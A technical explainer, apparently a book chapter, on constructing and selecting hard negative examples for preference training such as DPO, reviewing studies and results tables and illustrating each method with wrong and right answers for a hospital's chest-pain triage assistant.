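A good specialist model gets few of its training questions wrong, and a model trained repeatedly on a few examples may memorise them. Rao and colleagues therefore added similar questions from a large pool of existing training data. A tagging model first sorted all the questions by topic. Another program then turned each question into a vector, a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar vectors. Within each topic, they averaged the vectors of the questions the model got wrong and took the pool questions whose vectors were closest to that average. They used the pool's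 answer to each question as the chosen answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

For the hospital, a similar case might be this message, from a collection of old enquiries or from patient records:

> "I'm 66. Climbing the stairs this morning gave me a squeezing feeling in my chest and left arm. It has faded but not gone. Should I book a check-up?"

The hospital has to check the assistant's answer to the new case, because it may be right. If the assistant again suggests an appointment, that becomes the rejected answer, and a clinician's instruction to call emergency services becomes the chosen one.

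The results for Llama-2-7B, in percent, were:

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed demonstrations only | 34.1 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| Then pairs from errors | 36.3 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| Then pairs from errors and an equal number of similar cases | 38.1 | 28.2 | 23.7 |
| The same, with three times as many similar cases | 37.7 | 27.4 | 21.2 |
| SFT on the right answers to errors and similar cases | 32.6 | 28.1 | 18.0 |

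Similar cases helped most in mathematics and coding, but adding more of them than there were errors made the results worse. Without the rejected answers (last row), the model did worse at mathematics and instruction following. It did just as well in coding, where the right answers to the failed questions seem to account for the whole gain. Repeating the procedure for several rounds raised the three scores to 39.2%, 28.4% and 25.0%, while the model's average on general tests stayed at about 59%.

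### Changing one critical fact

Developers can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024), a model edits its own correct solutions to mathematics problems by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens in one step. A filter compares the two versions by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. In code completion, a developer can replace a real function name with an invented one.

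In the hospital's expert reasoning example, deleting a single word would be enough:

> "Relief on sitting down does rule one out, since pain from narrowed heart arteries often eases with rest."

The original had "does not rule one out". The edit reverses the critical fact, but it also makes the second half of the sentence contradict the first. A model could learn to reject the contradiction without learning anything about heart attacks, so the editor may have to adjust the surrounding text too.

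Another option is to edit the case and keep the original answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models answer medical questions, gives the example of a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The answer is 1,500 units for a 50 kg patient and 3,000 units for a 100 kg patient, so changing the weight from 50 kg to 100 kg makes the old answer a hard negative. *MedEinst* (2026) uses the same idea to test models. It changes one item in a patient's history from a collapsed lung to a blood clot in a deep vein and keeps the long description of symptoms the same.

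The hospital could start from a harmless message: "I'm 58 and have diabetes. I've had an ache in my jaw since the dentist filled a tooth yesterday. Can I wait and see her tomorrow?" The right answer is yes. The edited message adds one fact:

> "I'm 58 and have diabetes. My jaw has ached since the dentist filled a tooth yesterday, and for the last hour I've had a tight feeling across my chest. Can I wait and see her tomorrow?"

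"Yes, see your dentist tomorrow" is now a hard negative, and nobody had to write it.

Some edits do not change the right answer. In a second example from *Beyond Accuracy*, a model changed a patient's demographic details to make a different option correct, but the answer stayed the same. A developer who assumed the edit had worked would have marked a right answer as rejected. Changing the chest-pain patient's age from 58 to 48 would also leave the answer unchanged, because the patient still needs an ambulance. The study also relied on a model for the answer after each edit, so a new answer is not necessarily medically correct, and the hospital would need a clinician to confirm it.

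Edits can also change a case too much. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) keeps an edited case only if its edit similarity to the original is at least 0.80 and a combined score for wording and meaning is at least 0.85. Among the edits that pass, it favours those that most change the probability a model assigns to the diagnosis.

### Filtering with a verifier

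Where wrong answers are plentiful, the problem is choosing among them. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, started with about 600,000 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, written by a model with seven billion parameters. They built a checking program, MathVerifier, that compares each solution with a reference solution and scores six kinds of fault. A weighted sum gives the solution's wrongness:

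$$\text{wrongness} = 0.25\,s_{\text{ans}} + 0.20\,s_{\text{logic}} + 0.15\,(s_{\text{sym}} + s_{\text{sem}} + s_{\text{struct}}) + 0.10\,s_{\text{order}}$$

The scores measure a wrong final answer (*s*<sub>ans</sub>), contradictions between steps (*s*<sub>logic</sub>), errors in formulas or arithmetic (*s*<sub>sym</sub>), irrelevant content (*s*<sub>sem</sub>), missing or superfluous steps (*s*<sub>struct</sub>) and steps in the wrong order (*s*<sub>order</sub>). A second sum, called absurdity, leaves out the final answer and the arithmetic and gives most weight to logic and structure. The filter then works in four stages:

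| Stage | What remains |
|---|---|
| Remove empty, cut-off or nonsensical solutions | 520,000 solutions |
| Remove correct solutions with almost no faults | 380,000 solutions |
| Remove solutions that are completely off track | 280,000 solutions |
| Select pairs whose rejected solution has a wrongness of 0.3 to 0.7 and a marked fault in structure or logic | About 10,000 pairs |

One rejected solution is for a problem in which John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10% discount and pays with a $20 bill. The solution correctly calculates the discounted total as $10.80, but then subtracts the full price of $12 from $20, giving $8.00 in change instead of $9.20. MathVerifier's fault scores were 1.0 for the final answer, 0.41 for the logic and between 0.02 and 0.12 for the other faults. The formula gives a wrongness of 0.37, near the lower end of the range.

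A triage answer with the same structure would be:

> "Your age and diabetes raise the risk of heart disease, and tightness with an ache in the jaw fits a heart problem. Please ring your doctor tomorrow to arrange a heart tracing."

The reasoning is sound until the last step, which does not follow from the earlier ones. The third stage would remove the advice to put ice on an ankle.

Lu and colleagues tested the pairs on three models with 1.5 billion parameters. The one they had trained on mathematical demonstrations scored 65.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 76.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. DPO with the filtered pairs raised these scores to 67.1% and 80.1%. With random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, GSM8K rose only to 77.1% and MATH fell to 64.1%. The other two models showed the same pattern. Lu and colleagues suggest that random pairs do harm because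 some "correct" solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning, while some "incorrect" ones contain good reasoning and one mistake. But the filtered pairs also had unequal weights in the loss, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the filtering alone.

A hospital should weight faults by the harm they could do instead of copying the thresholds. A solution whose only fault is its final answer has a wrongness of 0.25, which is below the range, but in triage the wrong level of urgency may be the most important error, even if the rest of the answer is perfect. Developers of models that operate software can do something similar by checking each command against a list of serious errors.

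### Training a model to write convincing errors

A filter can only select errors that some model has already made. Di and colleagues trained a model to write more convincing ones, which they call plausible negative samples (PNS). They first trained a reward model to distinguish correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, by GRPO with the usual goal reversed. Each solution *y* earned the reward

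$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{rm}}(y) + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, wrong answer} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{cot}}(y) & \text{valid format, right answer} \\ -1 & \text{invalid format} \end{cases}$$

Here *r*<sub>rm</sub> is the reward model's score and *r*<sub>cot</sub> is a language model's rating of the reasoning, both from 0 to 1. The rating covers whether the steps are relevant and support the conclusion, and whether the solution follows the instructions and is cleanly written. The constants λ<sub>r</sub> and λ<sub>c</sub> weight the two scores.

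Without the penalty for an invalid format, a model could count as wrong just by leaving out its final answer. Di and colleagues also rounded the reward model's raw score to one of eleven values, so that the model producing the errors could not gain from tiny differences. In one example, the raw score was 3.34 for a convincing error, 3.21 for the correct solution and −3.13 for an error sampled in the ordinary way. After rounding and rescaling, *r*<sub>rm</sub> is 1.00 for the convincing error and 0.07 for the ordinary one.

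A model trained like this for triage might write:

> "At 58 with diabetes, you are right to think of your heart. But heart attack pain does not ease with rest, and yours did. This suggests stable angina, which your doctor can assess tomorrow."

Each step follows from the one before, but the claim about heart attacks is false. Di and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics when they had another model classify the errors. The convincing errors were mainly wrong facts, theorems or definitions inside a coherent argument, while the ordinary ones were mainly faults of logic.

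Di and colleagues then used the convincing errors as rejected answers in DPO, with the target model's own correct solutions as the chosen answers. They did this for three models that had already been through reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. The published averages over seven tests, five in mathematics and two in other subjects, were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
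|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original instruction-trained model | 35.28 | 29.01 | 19.70 |
| RL | 39.43 | 32.14 | 24.53 |
| RL, then SFT on failed reasoning | 37.86 | 31.89 | 23.42 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary sampled errors | 38.86 | 28.28 | 24.01 |
| RL, then DPO with errors from a model trained on a language model's ratings | 38.69 | 31.98 | 22.46 |
| RL, then DPO with PNS | 39.89 | 32.69 | 24.77 |

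PNS was the only kind of wrong answer that improved on RL for all three models, but by only 0.46, 0.55 and 0.24 points. Ordinary sampled errors lowered the average every time, by almost four points for the 3B model. The paper also miscalculates the averages by dividing the sum of seven scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives the 7B model 45.06 after RL and 45.59 with PNS, which is still a gain of only about half a point. The 2.03% improvement in the abstract does not follow from these scores.

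The gain was also uneven. The 7B model's score rose from 85.67% to 90.44% on ARC, the school science exam, but fell from 39.90% to 36.36% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It rose from 11.00% to 14.67% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or about one more problem solved out of 30.

Di and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. For this experiment they applied DPO to the 7B model without RL:

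| Source of the rejected answers | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.28 | 57.93 |
| Full PNS reward | 34.53 | 61.83 |
| Without rounding of the reward model's score | 32.34 | 59.44 |
| Without the reward model | 32.32 | 59.42 |
| Without the format requirement | 31.54 | 55.65 |
| Without the requirement that the answer be wrong | 26.99 | 49.76 |

Removing the requirement that negatives be wrong did by far the most damage. The error-writing model could then produce correct solutions, and DPO lowered their probability. In mathematics, the trained model scored more than six points lower than it did without preference training. Developers would not normally drop the check altogether, but this extreme case shows how harmful mislabelled negatives can be.

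The method carries a further risk for a hospital, because rewarding a model for inaccurate advice can cause emergent misalignment. A model that writes convincing medical errors should therefore only produce training data and never answer patients.

### Finding the step that went wrong

According to *InT* (2026), failed solutions often have many correct steps before their first mistake, and ordinary DPO penalises those steps too.

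Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, addressed this by looking for the step at which a solution becomes hard to rescue. They cut a failed solution after each step and had a model finish it several times. The share of attempts that reach the right answer estimates *Q*, the chance of success from that point. A step's advantage is the change in *Q* that it causes:

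$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

The first step with the lowest *Q* is the "first pit".

Suppose the triage assistant reasons in four steps, and the hospital has it finish the answer ten times after each of them:

| Step | Attempts that end with a call to emergency services |
|---|---|
| 1. Age and diabetes both raise the risk of heart disease. | 9 of 10 |
| 2. Tightness with jaw pain fits a cardiac cause. | 9 of 10 |
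| 3. Relief on sitting down rules a heart attack out. | 0 of 10 |
| 4. The patient can see a doctor tomorrow. | 0 of 10 |

The third step has an advantage of −0.9 and is the first pit. The hospital can keep the first two steps and make a preference pair, with "Relief on sitting down does not rule a heart attack out" as the chosen continuation and step 3 as the rejected one.

The shared opening then drops out of the DPO loss. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts, so for an opening *p* followed by a chosen step *s<sub>c</sub>* or a rejected step *s<sub>r</sub>*,

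$$\ell(x, p\,s_c) - \ell(x, p\,s_r) = \ell(s_c \mid x, p) - \ell(s_r \mid x, p)$$

The log-ratio of *p* appears in both terms on the left, so it cancels. Training changes the probability of the disputed step without directly penalising the sound reasoning before it.

Setlur and colleagues proved that DPO on a particular set of such pairs has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. In most of their experiments, they used a simpler version, in which the chosen answer was a complete correct solution and the rejected one was a failed solution cut off at the first pit. On GSM8K and MATH, this improved two seven-billion-parameter models by as much as training on eight times as many synthetic problems would have. DPO with ordinary pairs was no better than SFT.

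*GPO* (2025) also concentrates training on critical steps, and reports higher scores than ordinary DPO in all seven of its comparisons, by 1.05 to 6.67 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends pairs of single steps for models that operate web pages. In its example, two attempts reach the same page of a form, where one sets the priority to "High", as the task requires, and the other sets it to "Low". The pair contains only that step from each attempt.

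Finishing every partial solution many times takes a lot of compute, so some developers look for the first error directly. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) includes a prompt for having a strong model identify the number of the first wrong step, given the question, the right answer and the failed reasoning. The steps after that are harder to judge because, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues, they inherit the error, so nobody can say whether each is correct on its own. For example, "The patient can see a doctor tomorrow" would be reasonable if an earlier step had correctly ruled out a heart attack. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), on medical questions with images, therefore penalizes invalid steps exponentially more the earlier they occur.

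*CausalOPD* (2026) keeps the checked opening fixed and trains only on a repaired version of the first wrong step and what follows. It leaves out examples where the conclusion is wrong but the checker finds no faulty step. A hospital needs the same caution with first pits, because a low *Q* shows that the model rarely recovers after a step, but the step may still be true. For example, "Pain that eases with rest often comes from a muscle" could lead the assistant to a wrong conclusion every time, but making that sentence less probable would be a mistake when a patient has pulled a muscle.

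### Right answers marked as wrong

Every method above can produce mislabelled negatives. A scoring model may mark down a good answer because it differs from the reference, an edit may leave the right answer unchanged, and an answer key may be wrong, as seems to have happened often in Tian and colleagues' mathematics data. For the chest-pain message, a mislabelled negative might be:

> "Ring for an ambulance straight away, then unlock your front door and sit down until it arrives."

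A program that accepts only the words "emergency services" would reject this.

Researchers in text retrieval have studied the problem most closely. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the people who labelled MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions, saw only a few passages per question and picked the relevant ones. Developers then treated all other passages as wrong and used the ones most similar to the question as hard negatives, but those are also the most likely to contain an answer.

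Thakur and colleagues used a cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, to look for mislabelled passages, then rechecked the flagged questions with a stronger one, GPT-4o. They report that 56% of MS MARCO questions have at least one mislabelled negative, although the counts in their table give 67%. Each question has about 25 hard negatives, so the share of mislabelled passages is much smaller.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a more specific test. A language model reads each passage and copies out a sentence or two that help answer the question, or reports that there are none. It then ranks these extracts by how well they answer the question. If a supposed negative's extract ranks above the one from the original right passage, that negative also becomes a right passage. If its extract ranks lower, it is removed from the training data. Only passages without an extract remain as hard negatives.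 In one medical example, the question was what eye pressure is normal. The right passage gave a range of 12 to 21 millimetres of mercury, and a supposedly wrong one gave 10 to 21.

Both teams trained the same small search model and measured it by nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Treatment of mislabelled negatives | All 16 test sets | 7 sets unlike the training data |
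|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Drop every question that has one | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Drop only the mislabelled passages | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel them as right (Thakur and colleagues) | 0.515 | 0.445 |
| Relabel the best and drop the doubtful (Choi and colleagues) | 0.521 | 0.446 |

The mislabelled passages lowered the search model's score by about one point overall and two on unfamiliar material. Dropping whole questions did not help, because it also removed good examples.

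Detection can also introduce errors. Choi and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to get the result in the table, but when they used the smaller Qwen3-8B, the score fell to 0.501, lower than with no cleaning. The smaller model relabelled or removed seven in ten hard negatives, compared with about four in ten for the larger one, so it probably discarded many good ones. Even the stronger models agreed only modestly with people. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Qwen3-32B scored 0.373 and GPT-4o scored 0.390 in separate tests.

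A hospital could adapt the test by extracting the urgency level from each rejected answer and comparing it with a clinician's label. If they match, the answer may be acceptable, and a clinician should look at it. Relabelling is less useful here than in retrieval because a DPO pair needs one answer to be worse than the other. If both are good, the hospital has to replace the rejected answer or drop the pair.

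### When wording hides the clinical difference

A preference pair can be labelled correctly and still teach the model the wrong thing. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write reports on chest X-rays. Earlier methods usually took the radiologist's report as chosen and the model's report as rejected. The two reports differ in their findings, but also in sentence structure, word order and stock phrases, so the model can reduce its DPO loss by copying the radiologist's style.

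The hospital would have this problem if its clinicians wrote short answers and its assistant wrote long, sympathetic ones. To remove the difference in style, it could keep the assistant's wording in both answers:

| | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rejected | "I'm sorry to hear this, it must be worrying. Because the tightness eased when you sat down, it is safe to wait and see your doctor tomorrow." |
| Chosen | "I'm sorry to hear this, it must be worrying. Although the tightness eased when you sat down, it is not safe to wait, so please call emergency services now." |

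Hu and colleagues automated this kind of rewriting. A program extracts the medical findings from both reports and records whether each report describes them as present or absent. It then lists what the model got right, what it invented, what it missed and where it confused presence with absence. GPT-4o uses the list to correct the model's report while keeping its wording, and the corrected version becomes the chosen answer.

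Using the radiologists' original reports instead slightly raised the model's score on BLEU, which counts short sequences of words shared with the reference, but significantly lowered its clinical accuracy. A developer who looked only at BLEU would have chosen the worse pairs. The list of findings was also essential. In a test of this part of the method, RaTEScore, which measures agreement on medical findings, rose from 0.531 before DPO to 0.557 with the list, but fell to 0.518 without it.

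Hu and colleagues made further hard negatives by editing findings that the model had got right, but with low confidence. They replaced each finding with the model's second most probable choice. To keep the result plausible, they accepted a replacement only if a database of relations between radiology terms linked it to the other findings in the sentence.

Finally, they used each pair of reports twice. They searched the training data for a similar X-ray that matched the rejected report, and reversed the preference for that image. The model then had to use the image, because always favouring the same report no longer worked. On a large set of chest X-rays, one model's F1 score, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms, rose from 0.389 to 0.420 with standard DPO and to 0.437 with the reversed pairs. The hospital could do the same with its two messages about jaw ache. "See your dentist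 tomorrow" would be the chosen answer for the patient with the new filling, and the rejected answer when the message also mentions a tight chest.

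## How hard should a negative be?

In several experiments, models learned more from wrong answers that looked right than from obviously wrong ones. Near misses worked best for Likra, and Di and colleagues found that convincing errors helped slightly while ordinary errors did harm. Other researchers advise nearly the opposite, reporting that models improve when developers discard the pairs that are hard to rank, in one case half of the dataset.

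A hospital cannot simply follow both, because a filter for difficult pairs could remove its chest-pain pair.

### Removing difficult pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty by held-out loss, which is a model's loss on pairs it has not trained on. They split a collection at random into two halves, trained a model by DPO on each half and calculated its loss on the other. They did this three times and averaged the results for each pair:

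$$\text{difficulty}(x,y_c,y_r) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\ell_k(x,y_c) - \ell_k(x,y_r)]\bigr)$$

Here ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the log-ratio under the *k*th of the models that did not train on the pair. If all three models favour the right advice about chest pain by a margin of 0.4, the pair's difficulty is 0.513. If they favour the antacid by the same margin, the difficulty is 0.913.

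For each of 300 held-out pairs, Gao and colleagues recorded the training step after which a model reliably favoured the chosen answer. The order of difficulty was surprisingly similar across 40 runs with four models and different samples of the data. Within each model, the average step and the average held-out loss had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.93.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest pairs, starting with the very easiest. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general questions. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback instead of all of it raised the win rate from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The "9–16%" gain in the paper's abstract is therefore in percentage points. Easy pairs in random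 order worked about as well, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs, but performance still fell when training reached them. This makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but a minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, for example, the swap would have made 70% wrong. The two answers in a pair could also be equally good, in which case neither order is right. Better evidence comes from reversing only the pairs that a reward model had identified as mislabelled, which raised Mistral's win rate by just 0.6 points. Changing the learning rate did not help either.

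Gao and colleagues conclude that the difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on growing shares of a collection of about 7,000 pairs, adding the easiest first, and fitted a curve to the win rates from ten runs per size. The best share was 64% for the 3B model and 81% for the 14B model. Larger models can apparently learn from pairs that are too difficult for smaller ones, though the estimate comes from one small collection and uses a reward model as the judge. Ranking the pairs by difficulty with a 3B model also helped a 7B model slightly less than ranking them with the 7B model itself.

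Selective DPO has a particular risk for triage. A pair gets a high held-out loss when models trained on the rest of the collection prefer the rejected answer, which happens with wrong labels but also with rare exceptions to a common pattern. If most messages about pain that eases with rest call for reassurance, those models may well prefer the antacid advice, and Selective DPO would then discard the pair that corrects it.

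### Keeping only the better answer

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, kept the difficult pairs but stopped using their rejected answers. They measured difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models had given the two answers, which costs nothing extra when a collection already includes ratings. Their method, MixDPO, switches the loss at a threshold τ:

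$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} & s_c - s_r \geq \tau \\ -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t}) & s_c - s_r < \tau \end{cases}$$

Here *s<sub>c</sub>* and *s<sub>r</sub>* are the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers. The second line is the SFT loss, averaged over the *T* tokens of the chosen answer. With τ at 0.5, 7,387 of about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs counted as difficult. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on the other pairs, in order from the largest gap to the smallest, and then ran SFT on the difficult ones. SFT raises the probability of the chosen answer directly, so it avoids likelihood displacement.

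They also retested Selective DPO, with the newer GPT-4.1 as the judge. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to prefer long answers. For Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback, the two papers report, in percent:

| Training | Win rate (Gao and colleagues) | Length-controlled (Gao and colleagues) | Win rate (Pang and colleagues) | Length-controlled (Pang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
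| Before preference training | 4.6 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| DPO | 15.5 | 18.2 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| Selective DPO | 25.3 | 24.9 | 30.4 | 8.9 |
| MixDPO | – | – | 36.7 | 14.4 |

In the retest, Selective DPO's win rate was nearly double DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower, so much of its advantage may have come from longer answers. Gao and colleagues say that their method tends to favour longer answers. On a stronger version of Llama-3-8B, already trained to follow instructions, Selective DPO won only 1.1% of comparisons, compared with 20.3% for DPO. This low win rate could mean that the method is fragile or that the retest used unsuitable settings.

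MixDPO had the highest win rates in the table, but it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended questions. The same Llama model won 16.6% of comparisons there when trained with MixDPO and 20.4% when trained with DPO. The threshold also needs careful tuning. Raising it to 1.0 moved 18,653 pairs to SFT and cut the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, below DPO's. At 1.5, which moved about half of the pairs, the ordinary win rate fell to 2.6%. UltraFeedback's chosen answers seem to make rather poor demonstrations, because SFT on all of them gave a win rate of only 1.7%.

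Errors in the ratings also matter. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, the length-controlled rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%. They describe the lower result as comparable to other methods, but the drop removes the whole advantage over DPO on that measure.

A simpler approach is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss for every pair. Pang and colleagues tried this and got a win rate of 8.5% and a length-controlled win rate of 4.3%, both well below plain DPO. This suggests that it matters which pairs get the SFT loss. But the comparison covers only one model and one test, and the method scored below its starting point of 10.2%, so it may just have needed other settings.

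### Invented names in code

Difficult pairs in UltraFeedback often have no clear error, but developers can construct a clear error for code completion. Code-completion models fill gaps in a program as the programmer types, and small models often insert names that do not exist in the project.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, generated such errors for about 400,000 gaps taken from public code in eight programming languages. The programmer's original line served as the right answer, so nobody had to run the code. Three OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, wrote wrong versions with four types of error. In an early attempt, the models used names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus", which would have been too easy to spot, so the researchers told them to keep the names plausible.

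To measure how convincing each error was, they showed it to three smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. These judges saw the code before and after the gap and did not know that the completion might be wrong. The fool rate is the share of judges that called it correct:

$$\text{fool rate} = \frac{\text{judges that accept the wrong completion}}{3}$$

Erfanian and colleagues classed rates up to 0.33 as easy, those above 0.33 and up to 0.66 as medium, and anything higher as hard. They drew 5,000 examples from each group, with the same mix of languages and error types, and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They tested the copies on Delulu, a set of 1,950 gaps. The scores are the percentage of completions that exactly matched the right one. The invented errors in the table are for a program with the lines `import triage` and `level = triage.assess(message)`.

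| Type of error | Invented example | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | `import triage_core` | 36.9 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Method | `triage.rate_urgency(message)` | 30.4 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Parameter | `triage.assess(message, strict=True)` | 33.3 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| Undefined variable | `triage.assess(patient_text)` | 30.5 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| All types | | 32.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 |

Moving from easy to medium examples added nearly five points, and moving from medium to hard added another 0.3, which could easily be chance. Imports kept improving noticeably, while the other three types levelled off. Edit similarity, which gives credit for nearly correct text, was highest for medium examples, at 0.721, against 0.708 for hard ones.

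These figures come from SFT on the right lines alone, and the fool rate only determined which gaps the model practised on. The experiment therefore suggests that gaps where a convincing error is possible make better demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a model learns from seeing those errors as hard negatives.

Even that conclusion is shaky. All three copies scored below the untrained model's 42.9%. In earlier runs with 16,589 examples per group, the groups differed by less than one point. In another of the study's experiments, the model trained on a random 5,000 examples from the same pool scored only 18.7%, although a random sample should produce a score between those of the easy and hard groups. The paper does not explain this gap, which is much larger than the effect of difficulty. The same model reached 61.7% after training on 100,000 examples, but Erfanian and colleagues had not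 selected those by fool rate.

Erfanian and colleagues also trained on both sides of the 100,000 pairs. ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, reached 62.4% exact match, about the same as SFT, while DPO fell to 24.2%. They attribute the drop to DPO's tendency to keep writing past the end of the gap. But cutting off the extra lines raised exact match only to 25.8%, so most of the completions were wrong in other ways too. Evidently, a clear, plausible error on the rejected side is not enough to make DPO work.

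### Hard positives

A hard positive is a correct example that does not look correct. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested what hard positives add to hard negatives. They trained an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, to place statements close together when the same person would agree with both. Ordinary embedding models do this badly. For example, they give an opinion almost the same vector when "legal" is changed to "illegal".

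Blair and colleagues trained on triplets of an original opinion, a match that a participant with this opinion would accept, and a distractor with the opposite view. GPT-4o wrote hard matches by changing the wording but keeping the view, and hard distractors by reversing the view but keeping most of the wording. The researchers then made easy versions of both and tested the four pairings of easy or hard matches with easy or hard distractors, using the same 2,000 opinions. They did five training runs per pairing, each on 750 triplets.

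Each model was tested on 11 collections of real opinions, where it had to predict which of two statements a participant had rated higher, and on 875 hard triplets. Word overlap is the share of words a text has in common with the original opinion.

| Training triplets | Word overlap of match | Word overlap of distractor | Real opinions | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard match, hard distractor | 0.12 | 0.70 | 68.5% | 79.9% |
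| Easy match, hard distractor | 0.91 | 0.70 | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| Hard match, easy distractor | 0.12 | 0.12 | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Easy match, easy distractor | 0.91 | 0.12 | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No further training | – | – | 65.2% | 48.3% |

Hard negatives alone gave nearly the full gain on hard triplets, but only about half of it on real opinions. Word overlap may explain the difference. When the match is easy and the negative is hard, the match shares more words with the original, so a model can get many triplets right by counting shared words. When both are hard, the negative shares more words with the original, so counting them gives the wrong answer.

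Blair and colleagues make this precise by splitting the difference in score between match and distractor into two parts:

$$\text{score difference} = \Delta_{\text{view}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{wording}}$$

An ordinary embedding model has λ = 1. They proved that every λ from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower loss than λ = 1 if, for any given difference in view, wording favours the distractor on average. A model trained too long on such triplets would start to score statements lower for shared words, so they stopped after 46 updates.

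An embedding model does not write answers, so the result may not carry over fully to a triage assistant. But the hospital's filter for urgent messages has the same problem. The question about a father's heart attack is already a hard negative, and a matching hard positive would be "There's a weight on my breastbone and my teeth ache." If the hospital adds only the hard negatives, the filter might learn to ignore alarming words without learning to recognise an emergency described in unusual words.

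### A plausible error or no clear winner?

Some of the conflict arises because "hard" is used in two senses. It can mean that a wrong answer is worded almost the same as the right one. For example, deleting "not" from advice about chest pain barely changes the wording but makes the answer dangerously wrong. A pair may also be called hard because the two answers are close in quality and neither is clearly better.

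Two code answers can be worded similarly whether or not one of them has a clear error. The answers in one of Erfanian's pairs may differ by a single invented name, which breaks the program. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of preference collections, describes another set of code pairs whose answers often differ only in whether the code has comments, which is not a clear error.

The studies varied different properties:

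| Study | What made an example hard | Was the rejected side known to be wrong? | Result with harder examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamdan and Yuret | Plausibility of a wrong exam option | Yes, from the answer key | Higher exam scores |
| Di and colleagues | Plausibility of a wrong solution | Yes, from the final answer | Small gains on average |
| Blair and colleagues | Shared wording with the opposite view | Yes, by design | Better predictions |
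| Erfanian and colleagues | Number of judges fooled | Yes, by design, but unused in SFT | Higher scores in small runs |
| Gao and colleagues | High held-out loss | No | Lower win rates |
| Pang and colleagues | Small gap in ratings | No | Lower win rates with DPO |

Pang and colleagues came closest to testing the explanation directly. They ran DPO on 2,000 pairs whose answers had identical ratings. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% before preference training to 6.3% when both answers were good and 7.6% when both were bad. Mistral's rose slightly, from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9% respectively. They also found that pairs with a larger gap in ratings tended to have more similar embeddings. They suspect a weakness in the embedding model, but the finding is still a reason not to use similar wording as a measure of similar quality.

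Some difficult pairs must contain a real difference that small models fail to learn, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use more of these pairs. If the pairs were simply ties, a larger model should have no more use for them than a smaller one. *Learning More from Less* (2026), which deals with questions about charts, applies the same idea to edited images. It removes the pairs in which the original and altered charts look most alike, on the grounds that such subtle changes produce "noisy hard" samples. The right answer is known for these pairs, but a model that cannot see the change cannot learn from them.

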